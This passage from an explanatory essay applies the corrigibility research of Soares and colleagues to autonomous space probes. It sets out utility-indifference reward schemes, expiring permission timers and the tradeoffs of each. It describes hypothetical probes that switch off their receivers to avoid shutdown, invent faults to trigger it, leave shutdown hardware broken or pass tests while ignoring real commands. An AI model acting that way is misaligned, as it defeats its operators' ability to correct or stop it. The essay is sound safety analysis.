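The probe's own confidence matters just as much. With a perfect operator, deferring gains 20 points multiplied by the chance that the manoeuvre is bad. If the probe puts that chance at 1 percent, asking gains only 0.2 points, which even a short delay could outweigh. Not asking is fine if the 1 percent is accurate, but if it comes from a faulty sensor or a gap in the model, the probe will be least likely to ask when it most needs correction. The designers of Galileo and Cassini did not know about the oceans that later determined how the missions ended, and a planner built from their knowledge might have been confidently wrong.

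### Corrigibility

Corrigibility is a system's disposition to accept correction and shutdown by its operators. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues ask whether a machine could have this disposition even if it is certain of its goals. They want such a machine to tolerate shutdown, avoid deceiving or manipulating its operators, and repair its safety mechanisms if they break, or at least report the damage. Any machines it builds should also remain open to correction.

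One obvious method is to reward the machine for shutting down when told to. Suppose a probe can still earn 40 points for science.

- If shutdown earns 10 points, the probe gains 30 by preventing the command from arriving, perhaps by turning off its receiver.
- If shutdown earns 60 points, the probe gains 20 by provoking the command, perhaps by reporting a dangerous fault that does not exist.
- If shutdown earns exactly 40 points, the probe gains nothing either way.

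The third arrangement looks right, and Soares and colleagues study a more careful version of it, called utility indifference. But it has a serious weakness for a self-repairing probe, which gains nothing by maintaining its ability to receive shutdown commands. Suppose the part of the receiver that handles those commands breaks, and repairing it would use power that would otherwise earn 0.1 points of science. The probe would expect 40 points without the repair and 39.9 with it, so it would leave the part broken, even though it would not resist a shutdown command it received. A replicating probe might leave that part out of its copies for the same reason.

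Designers could add a separate reward for maintaining the receiver. They would then have to make sure the probe could not earn it with a receiver that passed its tests but ignored real commands. Soares and colleagues concluded that none of the proposals they examined had all the properties they wanted.

For today's probes, engineers can avoid much of this difficulty by keeping shutdown out of the planner's control. Remote Agent, for example, did not control whether operators disabled it. This becomes harder if the probe can rewrite its own software or rebuild its own hardware, as a century-long mission might require, because the planner could alter the equipment meant to control it.

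Companies have begun to write similar requirements for AI models on Earth. Microsoft's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, from September 2026, requires its models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so it is evidence of what the company wants rather than how its models behave. The draft also deals with machines whose operators can usually reach them at once, whereas a probe may have to decide what to do when no instruction arrives.

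### Permission that expires

Roy Sterritt and Mike Hinchey proposed one answer for NASA's planned swarms of small spacecraft in *Engineering Ultimate Self-Protection in Autonomic Agents for Space Exploration Missions* (2005). They borrowed it from apoptosis, the orderly self-destruction that many cells undergo unless they keep receiving signals to stay alive. A spacecraft built on the same principle would shut down unless it kept receiving permission to continue.

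A permission to operate that expires can stop a probe that no longer receives shutdown commands. If a swarm member's receiver broke and it began to endanger its neighbours, operators could not order it to stop, but it would stop when its permission ran out. The rest of the swarm could carry on the mission, so losing one healthy member by mistake might be acceptable. Galaxy 15's 21-day timer applies the idea to part of a satellite.

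When a probe stops receiving commands, a command-loss timer makes it search for contact until it succeeds, on the assumption that people still want the probe and something in the radio link has failed. Under apoptosis, the probe should stop in response to the same silence. It can't distinguish a broken radio from withdrawn permission by silence alone, since both produce no signal.

When a probe stops receiving permission to operate, whether it should shut down depends on how likely each explanation is and how much harm each mistake would do. Suppose that, in a given period, there is a 2 percent chance that the link fails while people still want the probe, and a 0.1 percent chance that they withdraw permission. A failed link is then 20 times as likely as withdrawn permission. If shutting down a wanted probe does 100 points of harm, shutdown is better only if leaving an unwanted probe running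 would do more than 2,000 points of harm.

An ordinary science probe in empty space would rarely do much harm, which supports the usual practice of trying to regain contact. A machine that could copy itself without limit might do far more, so its designers would have a much stronger case for treating silence as a refusal.

The timer also has to run longer than any expected gap in commands. A 21-day permission timer could have shut down both Voyagers during the recent repairs to the antenna used to command them. A longer timer avoids this, but it gives an unwanted probe more time to do damage.

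The signal delay to an interstellar probe would not interrupt its permission to operate, but it would slow the withdrawal of that permission. If operators sent a signal every week, a probe near Proxima Centauri would receive one every week, each about 4.2 years old. If they stopped sending, the probe would continue for another 4.2 years plus the length of its timer. Their decision to stop would also be based on news that was already 4.2 years old.

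Designers can limit the harm from a mistake by making the probe's first response to silence reversible. The probe could stop copying itself, cancel risky manoeuvres and turn off its main transmitter, while keeping its receiver on and maintaining its temperature and power. A later signal could then restart the mission if the silence came from a fault on Earth. If the probe's receiver had failed, it could still try its spare receivers before doing anything permanent.

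This compromise fails when waiting is dangerous. A probe that might hit Europa could still do so after going quiet, and by the time its permission expires it may have too little propellant left to steer away. Its designers would have to store a disposal manoeuvre on board and decide how long the probe should go without contact before performing it. If the limit is too short, a broken antenna on Earth could lead a healthy probe to destroy itself, but a probe that waits too long might no longer be able to carry out the manoeuvre.
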